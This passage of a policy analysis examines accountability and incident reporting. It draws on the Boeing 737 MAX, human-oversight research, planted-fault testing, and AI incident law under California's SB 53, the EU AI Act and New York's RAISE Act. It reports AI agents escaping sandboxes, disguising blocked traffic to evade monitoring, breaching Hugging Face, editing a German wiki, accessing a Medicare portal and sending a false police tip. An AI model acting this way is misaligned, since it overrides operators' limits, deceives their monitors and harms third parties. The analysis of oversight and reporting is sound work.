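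After that crash the FAA ordered airlines to give pilots instructions for handling the fault. On March 10, 2019, a false sensor reading set off MCAS on an Ethiopian Airlines flight. Its crew cut power to the stabiliser, found they could not move it by hand, and turned the power back on. All 157 people on board died. Fuller, earlier information would have given both crews a better chance, but the second crash suggests telling operators about a dangerous design may not be enough to make it safe.

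### Who at Boeing knew

| Fact | Who had it | Who lacked it |
|---|---|---|
| MCAS relied on one sensor | Engineers, one of whom questioned it in December 2015 | The chief project engineer who approved MCAS; pilots |
| A test pilot took more than ten seconds | Engineers and at least four authorised representatives | The chief project engineer, the head of the MAX programme and, as far as the committee could tell, the FAA |
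| MCAS had become more powerful | The managers who approved the change, and some FAA staff | The FAA group that decided on pilot training |
| The sensor alert did not work | Boeing staff, from 2017 | The FAA, airlines and pilots |

Michael Teal, the chief project engineer, told congressional staff that when he signed off on MCAS, he had not known about the single sensor, the repeated activations or the ten-second result. No engineers reported directly to him. If his account is right, he had the authority to stop the design but didn't know the facts that were reasons to stop it.

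The FAA's knowledge of MCAS was also fragmented. Boeing said it had told the agency about MCAS's expanded operating range "on numerous occasions" and that FAA staff had watched the software in test flights. But Boeing had introduced MCAS as a modification of an existing system and did not update its certification plans. The FAA staff who flew with MCAS and those who set training requirements also communicated poorly with each other.

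These facts support different verdicts. The ten-second result was plainly part of the aircraft's condition, and several people knew of it. Yet the committee conceded that Boeing "was not required to share this information", though it called the withholding "inexcusable" in the same passage, quoted by Courthouse News. Because the FAA had no right to the result, it was the victim of a bad rule. It was also the victim of structural secrecy if each employee thought that someone else had passed the result on. What Boeing told the FAA's training group about MCAS is closer to concealment, and it became the basis of a criminal case.

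### Who paid for the crashes

In November 2016 Forkner noticed in a simulator that MCAS was acting at low speed. He wrote to a colleague that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". The word "unknowingly" suggests that nobody had told him about the redesign when he wrote to the FAA in March. Prosecutors argued that after discovering the change, he kept it from the agency.

The Justice Department charged Boeing in January 2021 with conspiring to defraud the United States, and agreed to defer the prosecution in return for more than $2.5 billion, most of it compensation for airlines. Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA's training group. According to the agreement, senior management had not facilitated the misconduct. Forkner, one of the two pilots, was the only person charged. His lawyers called him a scapegoat and said that engineers had withheld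 information from him. A jury acquitted him in March 2022, so no individual was held criminally liable for the deception Boeing had admitted.

The case against the company also ended without a conviction. Prosecutors decided in 2024 that Boeing had broken the agreement, and Boeing agreed to plead guilty, but the judge rejected the plea deal, according to WTOP News' *US appeals court denies bid from families of Boeing 737 Max crash* (2026). In 2025 the Justice Department dropped the charge in exchange for a new settlement. Reuters' *Appeals Court Upholds Dismissal of Boeing Criminal Case* (2026) lists the terms as a $243.6 million fine, $444.5 million for victims' families and $455 million for Boeing's own compliance, safety and quality programmes. Judge Reed O'Connor approved the dismissal because he believed he had no power to refuse it, though he said the deal "fails to secure the necessary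 accountability". An appeals court upheld his ruling in March 2026 and declined in May to rehear the case, according to Curley's *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case* (2026).

Prosecutors defended the settlement by noting that a jury might have acquitted Boeing entirely, which was a real risk after Forkner's acquittal. The families' lawyer, Paul Cassell, objects in *A Fifth Circuit Bait-and-Switch to Ignore Crime Victims' Rights* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026) that the Justice Department negotiated the 2021 agreement without consulting the families, and that the courts called their challenge first premature and later too late.

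In 2022 Boeing paid a further $200 million, and its former chief executive Dennis Muilenburg paid $1 million, to settle charges that they had misled investors after the crashes. Neither admitted wrongdoing. Families of the victims have also taken Boeing to civil trial, and Law360's *Boeing, UN Worker's Family Set For 3rd Ethiopian Air Trial* describes one family preparing to ask a third federal jury in Illinois for damages. Measured against Bovens' definition, the company faced consequences, but the criminal charge against it never went to trial, and no executive had to answer in a criminal court for what the company had not told the FAA.

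### The moral crumple zone

After the crashes, some commentators blamed the pilots. Both captains had more than 5,000 hours on Boeing 737s, and neither had trained for a failure of MCAS.

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls the position they were in a "moral crumple zone." A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the driver. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Elish argues that the human operator of an automated system can absorb the blame for a failure, which protects the technology at the operator's expense. The operator was the person nearest to the system when it failed but had little control over what it did.

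One of Elish's examples is the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light in the control room went out, which the operators took to mean the valve had closed. It meant only that the system had sent the signal to close it. The operators then worsened the accident by cutting back the emergency cooling. Operators at another plant had made the same mistake 18 months earlier. An engineer at the company that designed both reactors had urged it in writing to send clear new instructions to all operators. The presidential commission on the accident found that 13 months had passed without any such instructions.

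An operator can also be at fault. In 2018 one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona while the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was looking away from the road. Investigators found she had been streaming a television show. They also found that Uber had disabled emergency braking while the computer was driving, that the system was not designed to alert her when she needed to brake, and that the company supervised its drivers poorly. Prosecutors decided there was no basis for charging Uber. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received probation.

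Elish's idea is a reason to ask what an operator knew and whether she had the time and authority to act on it, though it does not settle how much of the blame Vasquez deserved. An operator who ignores a clear warning has a weaker excuse than one whose employer withheld the warning.

### Engineers who supervise AI agents

Suppose the developer in the invented incident had seen its model probe firewalls in an earlier test but left this out of the notes for on-call staff. The engineer who treated the agent's outside traffic as a probable network fault would then have made a reasonable guess from the information she had. After a serious break-in, reviewers would start from her ticket and find that a human had the chance to stop the agent but let it continue.

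OpenAI's on-call staff were in a similar position in June 2026, when they saw no need to stop the evaluation behind the agents' message board. Another team had noticed forbidden internet access a month earlier. If the on-call staff had not heard about that access, much of the responsibility for their advice belongs to whoever should have told them. Their decision is harder to defend if they knew.

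Under OpenAI's new rule, staff pause an activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. This helps the operator because she no longer has to prove that there is danger. But it also makes her easy to blame if she wrongly clears an alert. A developer could reduce that risk by attaching a dated list of the model's known misbehaviour to every alert and storing the list with the decision. The operator would make a better decision, and investigators could later see what she had known when she made it.

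### Rules that merely require a human

Many AI rules call for human oversight, but Manheim and Homewood (2025) warn in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* that organisations sometimes include a human "to check a box" in a process that leaves no room for that person's judgement. The person may face too many alerts, lose skill through routine, or have to judge a system that works too fast. Manheim and Homewood doubt that anyone can meaningfully oversee a language model's changes to complex software in real time, because even the software's developers often don't understand what a change will do. They want developers to state which risk the human is there to catch, what makes that oversight feasible and how it could fail.

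Ben Green examined 41 such policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He argued that people are mostly unable to do what the policies ask of them, and that the policies make flawed systems look legitimate while moving responsibility from agencies and vendors to frontline staff. He proposed requiring agencies to show evidence that human oversight works before they rely on it.

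Experiments support much of this criticism. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to read mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of them deliberately wrong. The least experienced readers got about 80% of the cases right when the suggestions were correct and about 20% when they were wrong. The most experienced readers fell from 82% to 46%, so expertise reduced the effect but did not eliminate it. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua (2022) gave 181 recruiters AI recommendations of different quality and found that those with the better AI made less accurate assessments, apparently because they put in less effort.

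Contractors inserted bugs into code written by ChatGPT, and OpenAI researchers tested whether human reviewers could find them. IEEE Spectrum reported that paid human reviewers caught about 25% of the bugs, while an AI critic caught about 85%. This difference is a reason to give overseers automated help, though the critic also reported problems that did not exist.

Overseers can do well even when they cannot see the evidence. Akbir Khan and colleagues (2024) had people answer questions about stories they were not allowed to read. They answered 60% correctly without help and 88% when two AI models that had read the story argued for opposing answers. The judges benefited from having a second informant with a reason to expose the first one's errors. An overseer who depends on a single chain of reports has no such informant.

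These experiments measure how well people judge AI output, which is only part of an operator's job. None of them put engineers in charge of autonomous agents for weeks, with real deadlines and managers waiting for a release.

### Testing operators before and during the job

Nuclear regulators require evidence that a person in the control room will be able to help. To get a licence in the United States, a reactor operator must pass a written examination and an operating test that includes simulated emergencies. Licensed operators then repeat the operating test every year and take another written examination every two years.

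Simulators can also show when skilled operators fail. *The International HRA Empirical Study* (Forester et al., 2014) reports on 14 crews of working operators at a research simulator in Norway. Only one crew missed the 20-minute target for identifying and isolating a leak inside a steam generator, a standard accident. When a second fault hid the usual radiation readings, half of the crews missed a 25-minute target. Seven crews also faced a relief valve that was leaking while its indicator showed it as closed, much as at Three Mile Island, and none of them isolated it within five minutes. These licensed crews failed when they had false information about the system's condition, and it would be wrong to blame those failures on a lack of ability.

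Airports test screeners while they work. Software inserts a fake image of a gun or a bomb into the X-ray of a real bag and records whether the screener reports it. The screener then learns that the image was fake. Because the software logs every fake threat, supervisors can count the ones screeners miss, which they can't do with real weapons that nobody noticed.

Frequent test images also help because people are more likely to miss things that rarely appear. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues (2005) had volunteers search for tools in images that resembled X-rayed luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. An engineer watching for an agent's escape is looking for something even rarer. Planting more faults may keep her alert, but her measured performance will then be better than if she saw only real faults.

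A good score on planted images does not prove that a checkpoint works. In 2015, ABC News reported that undercover investigators had carried mock weapons and explosives past American airport screeners in 67 of 70 attempts. Those tests covered the whole checkpoint, including body scans and searches by hand.

### Planted faults and rehearsed reports at AI companies

A developer could adapt the method by inserting a fake record of an agent's escape into its monitoring system. The testers would record whether the on-call engineer noticed it, how long she took to pause the run and how she described it in the ticket. They could then trace the report up to the board to see whether it still warned about an agent or only mentioned a network fault.

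Staff at American nuclear plants already practice reporting emergencies. In an emergency, they have 15 minutes to classify the event and another 15 to notify state and local authorities. The regulator tracks, mostly through drills, how often staff make classifications, notifications and safety recommendations correctly and on time, and it increases its scrutiny of a plant if that rate falls below 90%.

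Rehearsing the whole chain matters because incidents get lost between levels, as doubts do when people summarise one another's summaries. Suppose an incident must pass from the engineer to her manager, then to the safety team, the executive and the board. If each of the four handovers passes on 80% of incidents, independently of the others, the board hears of 0.8⁴, or 41%, of them. Perfecting one handover raises the share only to 51%. For the board to hear of 80%, each handover would have to pass on about 95%. Through a separate route with two handovers, say from the engineer to an independent safety officer and then to the board, the board would hear of 64%. With both routes, it would hear of about 79%, if they failed independently.

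How many planted faults would it take to trust the chain? If the true miss rate is m, the chance of getting through n planted faults without a miss is (1 − m)ⁿ. The highest miss rate that a clean record leaves plausible at 95% confidence is the one that would produce such a record only 5% of the time:

(1 − m)ⁿ = 0.05, so m = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Planted faults, none missed | Miss rate still possible at 95% confidence |
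|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |

A team that catches all 30 planted faults may still miss about one real incident in ten. To rule out a miss rate above 1%, a company needs about 300 tests without a miss. It can save effort by planting faults at the bottom of the reporting chain and checking what reaches the board. Thirty tests of the whole chain give as much assurance about it as 30 tests of each of its four handovers, which would take 120 tests. These figures assume that the planted faults resemble real ones and that staff can't tell them apart.

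### Why an executive who hides incidents will pass

Tests with planted faults measure attention and skill. An executive who would hide from the board that an AI system has escaped still has good reason to report a planted escape, because the testers already know about it and reporting it does her no harm. If she recognises the exercise, she can behave well until it ends, much as Volkswagen's cars limited their emissions when they detected a test.

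Tests can measure a little of people's willingness to report problems. Companies send their own staff fake phishing emails, which imitate messages that trick readers into clicking a harmful link. Verizon's *2024 Data Breach Investigations Report* found that 20% of recipients reported the email, but only 11% of those who clicked on it did. Reporting seems less likely when it means admitting a mistake, though people who clicked may also not have realised the email was fake. A developer could get similar evidence about its own staff by checking whether an engineer who misses a planted escape, and discovers her error an hour later, reports it.

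A test of an executive would have to be much harsher. She would need to believe that an escape was real, that reporting it would delay an important release, and that nobody else would find out. A board could arrange that once or twice, but doing so would delay a product and lose some of her trust. Even if she reported honestly in three such tests, a 63% rate of concealment would still be possible.

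Real incidents make a better test of honesty than invented ones. An outsider could pick 30 old entries at random from the engineers' logs and trace how each level up to the board described them. The executive would have made her decisions before she knew which entries would be picked, so she could not behave well only for the test. If her summaries repeatedly described escapes as network faults, the outsider would have grounds to ask her why, provided that the logs were complete and the company gave the outsider access to them.

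## What the law requires developers to report

Whether OpenAI concealed the German wiki episode depends partly on who had a right to know about it, and under US federal law probably nobody did. In *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, Merken and Scarcella (2026) found no general federal duty on AI developers to disclose dangerous model behaviour that has not caused concrete harm. Other laws apply only when something else has also gone wrong. A listed company must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors, and all 50 states require companies to notify people when certain personal data leaks. The Federal Trade Commission can pursue a company that misrepresents the safety of its products. An agent that leaves its sandbox and edits a dormant website is unlikely to trigger any of these laws.

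California, the European Union and New York have passed laws aimed specifically at the developers of the most capable models.

| | California's SB 53 | EU AI Act, Article 55, with its Code of Practice | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations | Developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes above 10²⁵ calculations | Large frontier developers, from January 1, 2027 |
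| To whom | The state's Office of Emergency Services | The EU's AI Office | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| How fast | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | "Without undue delay" in the Act; 2 to 15 days in the Code | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

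New York's deadline and penalties are those that Governor Kathy Hochul's office announced when she signed the bill in December 2025.

### What counts as an incident in California

SB 53, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces in full, covers four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or alters or copies them, and death or bodily injury results.
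- A catastrophic risk materialises and does harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and death or bodily injury results.
- A model deceives its developer to get round the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk". Deception during a test designed to elicit it does not count.

A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy more than $1 billion of property, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents to which the model contributes by helping to make a weapon of mass destruction, by committing a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or by evading the control of its developer or user.

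This definition sets a high threshold for reporting stolen weights. For example, a developer would not have to report that a foreign intelligence service had copied its most dangerous model if the service had not yet hurt anyone with it.

Only the deception clause can apply before anyone gets hurt, and it leaves the developer a lot of room for judgement. If an engineer sees that a model has disguised its network traffic, for example, her company has to decide whether the disguise was "deceptive", whether it was aimed at the company's own controls, and whether it made a catastrophe materially more likely. If any answer is no, the company files no report, and the state does not learn that the company considered the question.

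A report can be very short. It needs the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved internal use of the model. The developer does not have to attach logs. Members of the public can also file reports through the confidential portal described in Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*.

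SB 53 sets penalties only for large developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, including their affiliates' revenue. A smaller company that trains a frontier model must also report incidents, but the act sets no fine if it fails to. Only the state's Attorney General can sue to collect the penalties.

Lawmakers expected some of the law's definitions to become outdated, so they required California's Department of Technology to recommend updates every year to the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. This requirement does not cover the definition of a critical safety incident.

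### Summaries of internal use

Large developers must also send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models. These summaries are due every three months unless the developer notifies the office in writing of "another reasonable schedule." This is one of the few legal channels for a government to learn about a model that the public doesn't know exists.

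The law does not specify what a summary must contain. A developer that made few assessments would have little to summarise. However, its published safety framework must describe how it assesses and manages the risks of internal use, and the state can fine it for not following that framework. According to Charnock and colleagues, New York's law will also require confidential quarterly summaries. The clause they quote on internal use is almost identical to California's.

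Under the EU's Code of Practice, a developer sends the AI Office a report on each model before placing it on the market. The report has to describe how the model has been used, including to build and check other models. A developer may therefore never file such a report for a model it uses only internally.

The summaries and incident reports that California receives are exempt from its public records law. According to CalMatters (2025), officials can share incident reports with the legislature and the governor, perhaps in redacted form. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must also produce an annual report containing anonymised, aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed.

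### Where Europe's deadlines come from

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires developers of the most advanced models to track serious incidents and report them without undue delay, but it specifies no number of days. Press reports often attribute limits of 15 days and two days to the article, which Charnock and colleagues trace to Measure 9.3 of the Code of Practice, a separate document that independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025.

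BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a law firm's summary, makes the same mistake of attributing the time limits to the Act. One likely cause is Article 73, which does set deadlines. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents* lists them as 15 days in general, 10 days if someone may have died and two days for a widespread infringement. But Article 73 applies to high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, as the European Commission (2025) explains in its draft guidance. An escaped research agent at a frontier developer would normally fall under Article 55 instead.

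The Code's reporting deadlines depend on the type of harm. A developer has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, and up to 15 days for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. Each period starts when the developer becomes aware of the incident. According to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), a reasonable suspicion that the model caused an infrastructure failure is enough to require a report, so a developer cannot wait for proof.

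According to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), signatories must send updates every four weeks after the first report and a final report within 60 days of the incident's resolution. They must give the chain of events and the root cause, which is far more than the "short and plain statement" California requires. They also commit to looking for incidents in press coverage, research papers and incident databases, so a signatory would struggle to justify missing what outsiders had already published about its agents.

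The Code is voluntary, but according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, regulators will assume that a developer complies with the Act if it signs the Code and follows it. A company that refuses to sign must still report without undue delay, and must show in some other way that it does. A signatory that takes eight days to report a breach has missed the Code's limit, but the Commission would have to establish a violation of the Act before it could fine the company. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission could not fine developers of general-purpose models until August 2, 2026, after the wiki edits and the Hugging Face break-in had taken place.

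Like California's law, the Code applies to models that are not yet on sale. Its reporting commitment covers a model's whole life, as act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* points out. But developers have some discretion because, as Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act GPAI Model Obligations in Force* notes, the Code does not settle the criteria for when an incident is serious enough to report.

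### Three incidents under three laws

| Incident | SB 53 | Article 55 and the Code | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| German wiki | Arguable under the deception clause | OpenAI filed a report; its date and legal basis are not public | Not yet in force |
| Hugging Face breach | Arguable, but only if exploiting a software flaw counts as deception | Probably reportable as a serious cybersecurity breach, within five days | Not yet in force |
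| Medicare portal | Probably not reportable on the known facts | Unclear: a government site outside the EU, and no personal data reached | Not yet in force |

KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* concludes that OpenAI did not have to report the Hugging Face breach in California. The article omits the law's deception clause and describes the law as covering only incidents that injure or kill someone or cause catastrophic harm. It also states that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. However, the exclusion covers only tests designed to make a model deceive its developer, and OpenAI was testing whether its models could hack.

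KQED may still be right about the result, because breaking into systems doesn't necessarily involve deceiving anyone. The agents found an unknown flaw in an internal service and moved from machine to machine until they reached one with internet access. If a court took "deceptive techniques" to include stolen credentials and disguised traffic, it would then have to decide whether the breach showed a materially increased risk of catastrophe. The law lists an unsupervised cyberattack as one route to catastrophe, so the argument for reporting is stronger than KQED suggests.

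The German wiki incident caused far less damage but fits the deception clause better. The agents were doing ordinary research tasks, so the exclusion for tests does not apply. One of their tricks made a blocked request look like traffic to a permitted address, which is close to a textbook case of deceiving the developer's monitoring. OpenAI could reply that agents swapping quiz answers on an old website shows little added risk of an event that kills 50 people. Nobody has tested in court how much extra risk counts as "material".

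There is less to dispute in Europe, because OpenAI filed a report about the wiki, as the European Commission confirmed on September 7. The filing doesn't prove that the company had a duty to report, since a cautious lawyer may report a borderline case. The report may also have been late. If the visit from OpenAI's network on June 21 meant that the company was aware of the incident, even the longest deadline in the Code expired on July 6.

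The Medicare case escapes the reporting requirements for a different reason. An agent entered a government site without permission, but it injured nobody, reached no personal information and, as far as anyone has said, deceived none of OpenAI's monitors. It might still count as a serious cybersecurity breach under the Code. If so, OpenAI had to tell the AI Office by September 5 at the latest, even if it discovered the access on August 31. It is unclear whether an intrusion in Australia counts as a serious incident under a European law.

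Meeting all these deadlines would not have helped the wiki's moderator. SB 53 does not require developers to warn the victim, and state data breach laws don't cover a website filled with an agent's notes, because they protect people whose personal data has leaked.

Outsiders also cannot check whether OpenAI told California about any of the three incidents, because the state keeps its files on such incidents confidential. After the Hugging Face breach, an OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had been in contact with law enforcement and other authorities, KQED reports.

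### Did OpenAI break SB 53 in February 2026?

SB 53 lets each large developer write its own safety framework but requires the developer to follow it. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first of its models that it rated a "high" cybersecurity risk. In the first public accusation under the law, a watchdog group called the Midas Project claimed that OpenAI's framework required special safeguards for such a model, including some against deception and sabotage, and that OpenAI had released it without them.

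OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only for a model that also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, reports that the company called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had clarified its intent in the safety report published with the model. OpenAI had concluded from indirect tests and expert judgement, including that of its Safety Advisory Group, that the model lacked such autonomy, but admitted that it had no definitive way to measure this. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the same documents and did not find them ambiguous.

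The law requires a developer that materially changes its framework to publish the new version, with a justification, within 30 days. OpenAI had nothing more to publish if the clarification in its safety report only explained what the framework already meant, but if the clarification narrowed the framework, OpenAI had to amend the framework itself and justify the change.

An honest misreading might not protect the company either. SB 53 excuses a false statement made reasonably and in good faith, but it has no similar exception for a company that fails to follow its own framework. However, the penalty depends on how serious the violation is, and a dispute over one phrase is unlikely to bring the maximum.

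The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation, so the accusation remains a claim by critics, which OpenAI disputes. The accusation does point to a weakness in the law, because a developer is harder to catch violating its own framework if the framework is vague. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, says the law requires little more than a voluntary plan and honesty about it.

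### What OpenAI and the White House added

Kai Chen, who leads research on OpenAI's alignment team, told Fried and Sabin in September 2026 that the company was setting its own disclosure rules because the industry had no shared framework with explicit standards. OpenAI aims to report simple cases within six business days and those needing minor investigation within 12, or about eight and 16 calendar days. For simple cases, that is faster than the 15 days California allows, and OpenAI's reports are public rather than confidential.

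OpenAI can publish an initial notice before it finishes investigating a more complex case, but it has not promised to. It also reserves the right to delay details for legal or security reasons. Employees who are overruled when they think an incident should be public can appeal to senior leadership, so management still makes the final decision.

These targets could become binding indirectly. SB 53 requires large developers to describe in their frameworks how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents. If OpenAI wrote its timetable into its framework, it could face a fine for missing a deadline. If the timetable stays in a blog post, the state could act only by showing that OpenAI had made a misleading statement about catastrophic risk or its framework.

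In October the White House's new Super Intelligence Force declared that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. According to Hoefer, the task force held its first formal meeting a few days later and assigned Emil Michael, who oversees research and engineering at the Department of War, to design a reporting process. The next day the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) issued guidance on preparing for and responding to incidents.

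The guidance has the broadest definition. A "control incident" occurs when an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and thereby compromises its operator's limits, even if nobody outside the company is affected. The definition excludes cases where an agent misbehaves mainly because an attacker fed it instructions. The agencies also ask developers to report near-misses, which are events that stopped short of an incident but made one reasonably foreseeable. Developers are also asked to keep tamper-resistant logs, reconstruct what the agents did and strengthen their controls before resuming.

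The wiki and the Hugging Face breach would clearly count as control incidents, and the Medicare access probably would too. A developer would not have to determine whether 50 people might have died. But the guidance is voluntary, and a task force's demand is not a statute.

As of early November 2026, the federal demand was not yet binding. Hoefer describes a process that is still being designed, and the bill that Merken and Scarcella mention, which would require companies to report attempts to evade human oversight, was only a proposal in September. The next firm date is January 1, 2027, when New York's act takes effect. California could also act without new legislation, because SB 53 allows the Office of Emergency Services to accept compliance with federal guidance in place of the law's own reporting rules if the federal standard is at least as strict. A developer that chose this route and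 then ignored the guidance would violate California law.

### What a report on internal models should contain

If developers must send in summaries of internal use, somebody has to decide what goes in them. Charnock and colleagues drew up a list of disclosures and picked four as priorities, because they thought these would tell an overseer a lot at little cost to the company:

- which worrying behaviours the developer monitors for, and what it plans to do if it sees them;
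- how the internal models' abilities differ from those of public models;
- what safeguards apply to internal models;
- what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews, and how.

The last item is the most revealing because it gives overseers a number they can track over time. If experts reviewed 90% of changes in one quarter and 40% in the next, overseers would know that the company had handed much of the checking to machines.

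Charnock and colleagues suggest an update every 90 days or whenever internal use changes significantly, whichever comes sooner. The public would get a general account, while regulators and trusted evaluators would get the sensitive details in confidence. A fixed schedule is easier to enforce because a missing report is obvious. Reports triggered by changes are more timely, but they depend on the developer noticing and admitting the change. Combining the two makes sense for a system that can gain new abilities between quarterly reports.

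Charnock and colleagues also argue that developers have only weak incentives to mislead, since a written record can embarrass them later. This seems optimistic, because a record can embarrass a company only if someone can compare it with the facts, and they concede that outsiders can hardly verify a report without access to the models and the systems around them. They argue more persuasively that a company that has to publish unfavourable findings about its own governance may stop looking for them.

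### Seven disclosures in 307 incidents

Filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) show what companies report when no rule mentions AI incidents. A listed company must tell investors about material risks, and it can be liable for misleading them. In *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, Chincholikar and Chawla (2026) took 307 incidents, dated 2019 to 2026, from a public database that relies largely on press coverage and matched them to 21 listed American companies. They searched the company's filings for the 12 months after each incident.

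| What the filings contained | Incidents |
|---|---|
| The incident itself | 4 |
| Only a lawsuit, investigation or other legal consequence | 3 |
| General language about the same kind of technology or harm | 278 |
| Nothing related | 22 |

An investor could trace only seven incidents, or 2.3%. Even the general language covered both the technology and the harm in only 84 of the 278 cases, and just one of the two in the rest. Most of the incidents that did appear involved a court case or a specific financial cost, such as a loss of about $304 million at the property company Zillow and one of about $478 million at General Motors from Cruise.

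Chincholikar and Chawla read all the relevant filings for 40 of the other incidents to check for disclosures their searches had missed, and found none. They had too few disclosed cases to tell whether companies disclose severe incidents more often than mild ones. Two of the 42 severe incidents appeared in filings, compared with four of the 215 mildest.

These figures do not show that companies illegally withheld 300 incidents. Chincholikar and Chawla stress that an incident in the database may not have been material to investors, and they did not search press releases or company blogs. The sample also excludes private companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic. Because it contains only incidents that had already become public, it cannot show how often companies disclose incidents that nobody else has noticed.

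Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, reached a similar result with a larger sample. They used AI models to classify 1,901 incidents and the filings that came before and after them, and checked samples by hand. Companies themselves reported fewer than 2% of the incidents. The two studies share some records, so they are not fully independent. Filings mentioned the relevant kind of risk for 67% of system failures but only 2% of harms to society at large, such as damage to the supply of reliable news.

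A risk is material if a reasonable investor would consider it important, so harm to a third party appears in a company's filings only when it threatens to cost the company money. Anthropic filed for a stock market listing in October 2026 and will take on these disclosure duties if it lists. Investors would then hear about an expensive escape, but might never hear about one like the false tip to the Philadelphia police, which cost Anthropic almost nothing.

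### Floods, leaks and self-incrimination

Companies have three main reasons to resist a broader duty to report: trivial reports might overwhelm regulators, the reports might leak, and prosecutors or plaintiffs might use them as evidence. The aviation industry has dealt with these problems for half a century.

In December 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early on its way to Washington and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's. In 1975 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a scheme for reporting such near-misses. Pilots had little reason to confide in the agency that could suspend their licences, so NASA took over collecting the reports the following year.

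NASA removes the names from reports before it shares them. The FAA may not use the reports to punish the people who sent them, and it waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it within 10 days. These protections don't cover crimes or accidents. Airlines must separately notify accident investigators at once when an aircraft crashes.

The aviation scheme receives roughly 100,000 reports a year, which suggests that volume alone is manageable. If 15 AI developers each reported 20 near-misses a week, an agency would receive 15,600 a year, less than a sixth of aviation's total. The greater danger is that reports become less informative. Allmendinger and colleagues cite research finding that cybersecurity warnings in SEC filings had some connection with later breaches until the SEC issued guidance in 2011. Companies then began to include the warnings regardless of their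 actual exposure, and the connection weakened. Developers would have less room for standard phrases if they had to report what the agent did and which control failed, rather than describe "risks".

Leaks are a concern when a report describes an unfixed hole in a safeguard. California restricts reports on internal use to staff who need to see them, and EU law puts confidentiality duties on the AI Office. Anonymity would protect AI developers much less than it protects pilots. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the Code says that the experts who led its drafting assumed it would apply to only five to 15 companies. With so few companies, a reader could often guess which one had filed an anonymous report about an agent and a package server.

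The fear of self-incrimination is the hardest to answer. Hoefer observes that a candid report records what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew, all of which a plaintiff or prosecutor would want. The Code states that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, but that does not stop anyone from using the facts in it. In California, the Attorney General can sue a developer and may also pass its reports to other agencies, and SB 53 does not forbid using a report in court. A lawyer who reads the law this way will advise a developer to interpret "critical safety incident" as narrowly as possible.

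Aviation treats near-misses differently from accidents. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024) examines reporting systems in other fields and favours a similar mix of mandatory and voluntary reporting for AI. A developer would have to report any event in which an agent entered someone else's system, and could face a fine for hiding it. It could report near-misses to a neutral body that had no power to fine it. The protection should cover the report but not the event it describes, so that a company could not keep evidence of a break-in out of court by reporting it.

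The comparison with aviation has limits. Causes recur there because thousands of crews fly similar aircraft on the same routes, whereas records in the AI Incident Database range from a system that mistook the text on a pedestrian's shirt for a licence plate to a chatbot accused of influencing a suicide. The comparison may fit agents at frontier developers better, since several companies have reported agents escaping through similar weaknesses. Support for a shared record is also growing. Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025) describes a call by the Future Society, a nonprofit, for a national AI incident database, an idea that groups at Stanford and elsewhere have also backed.

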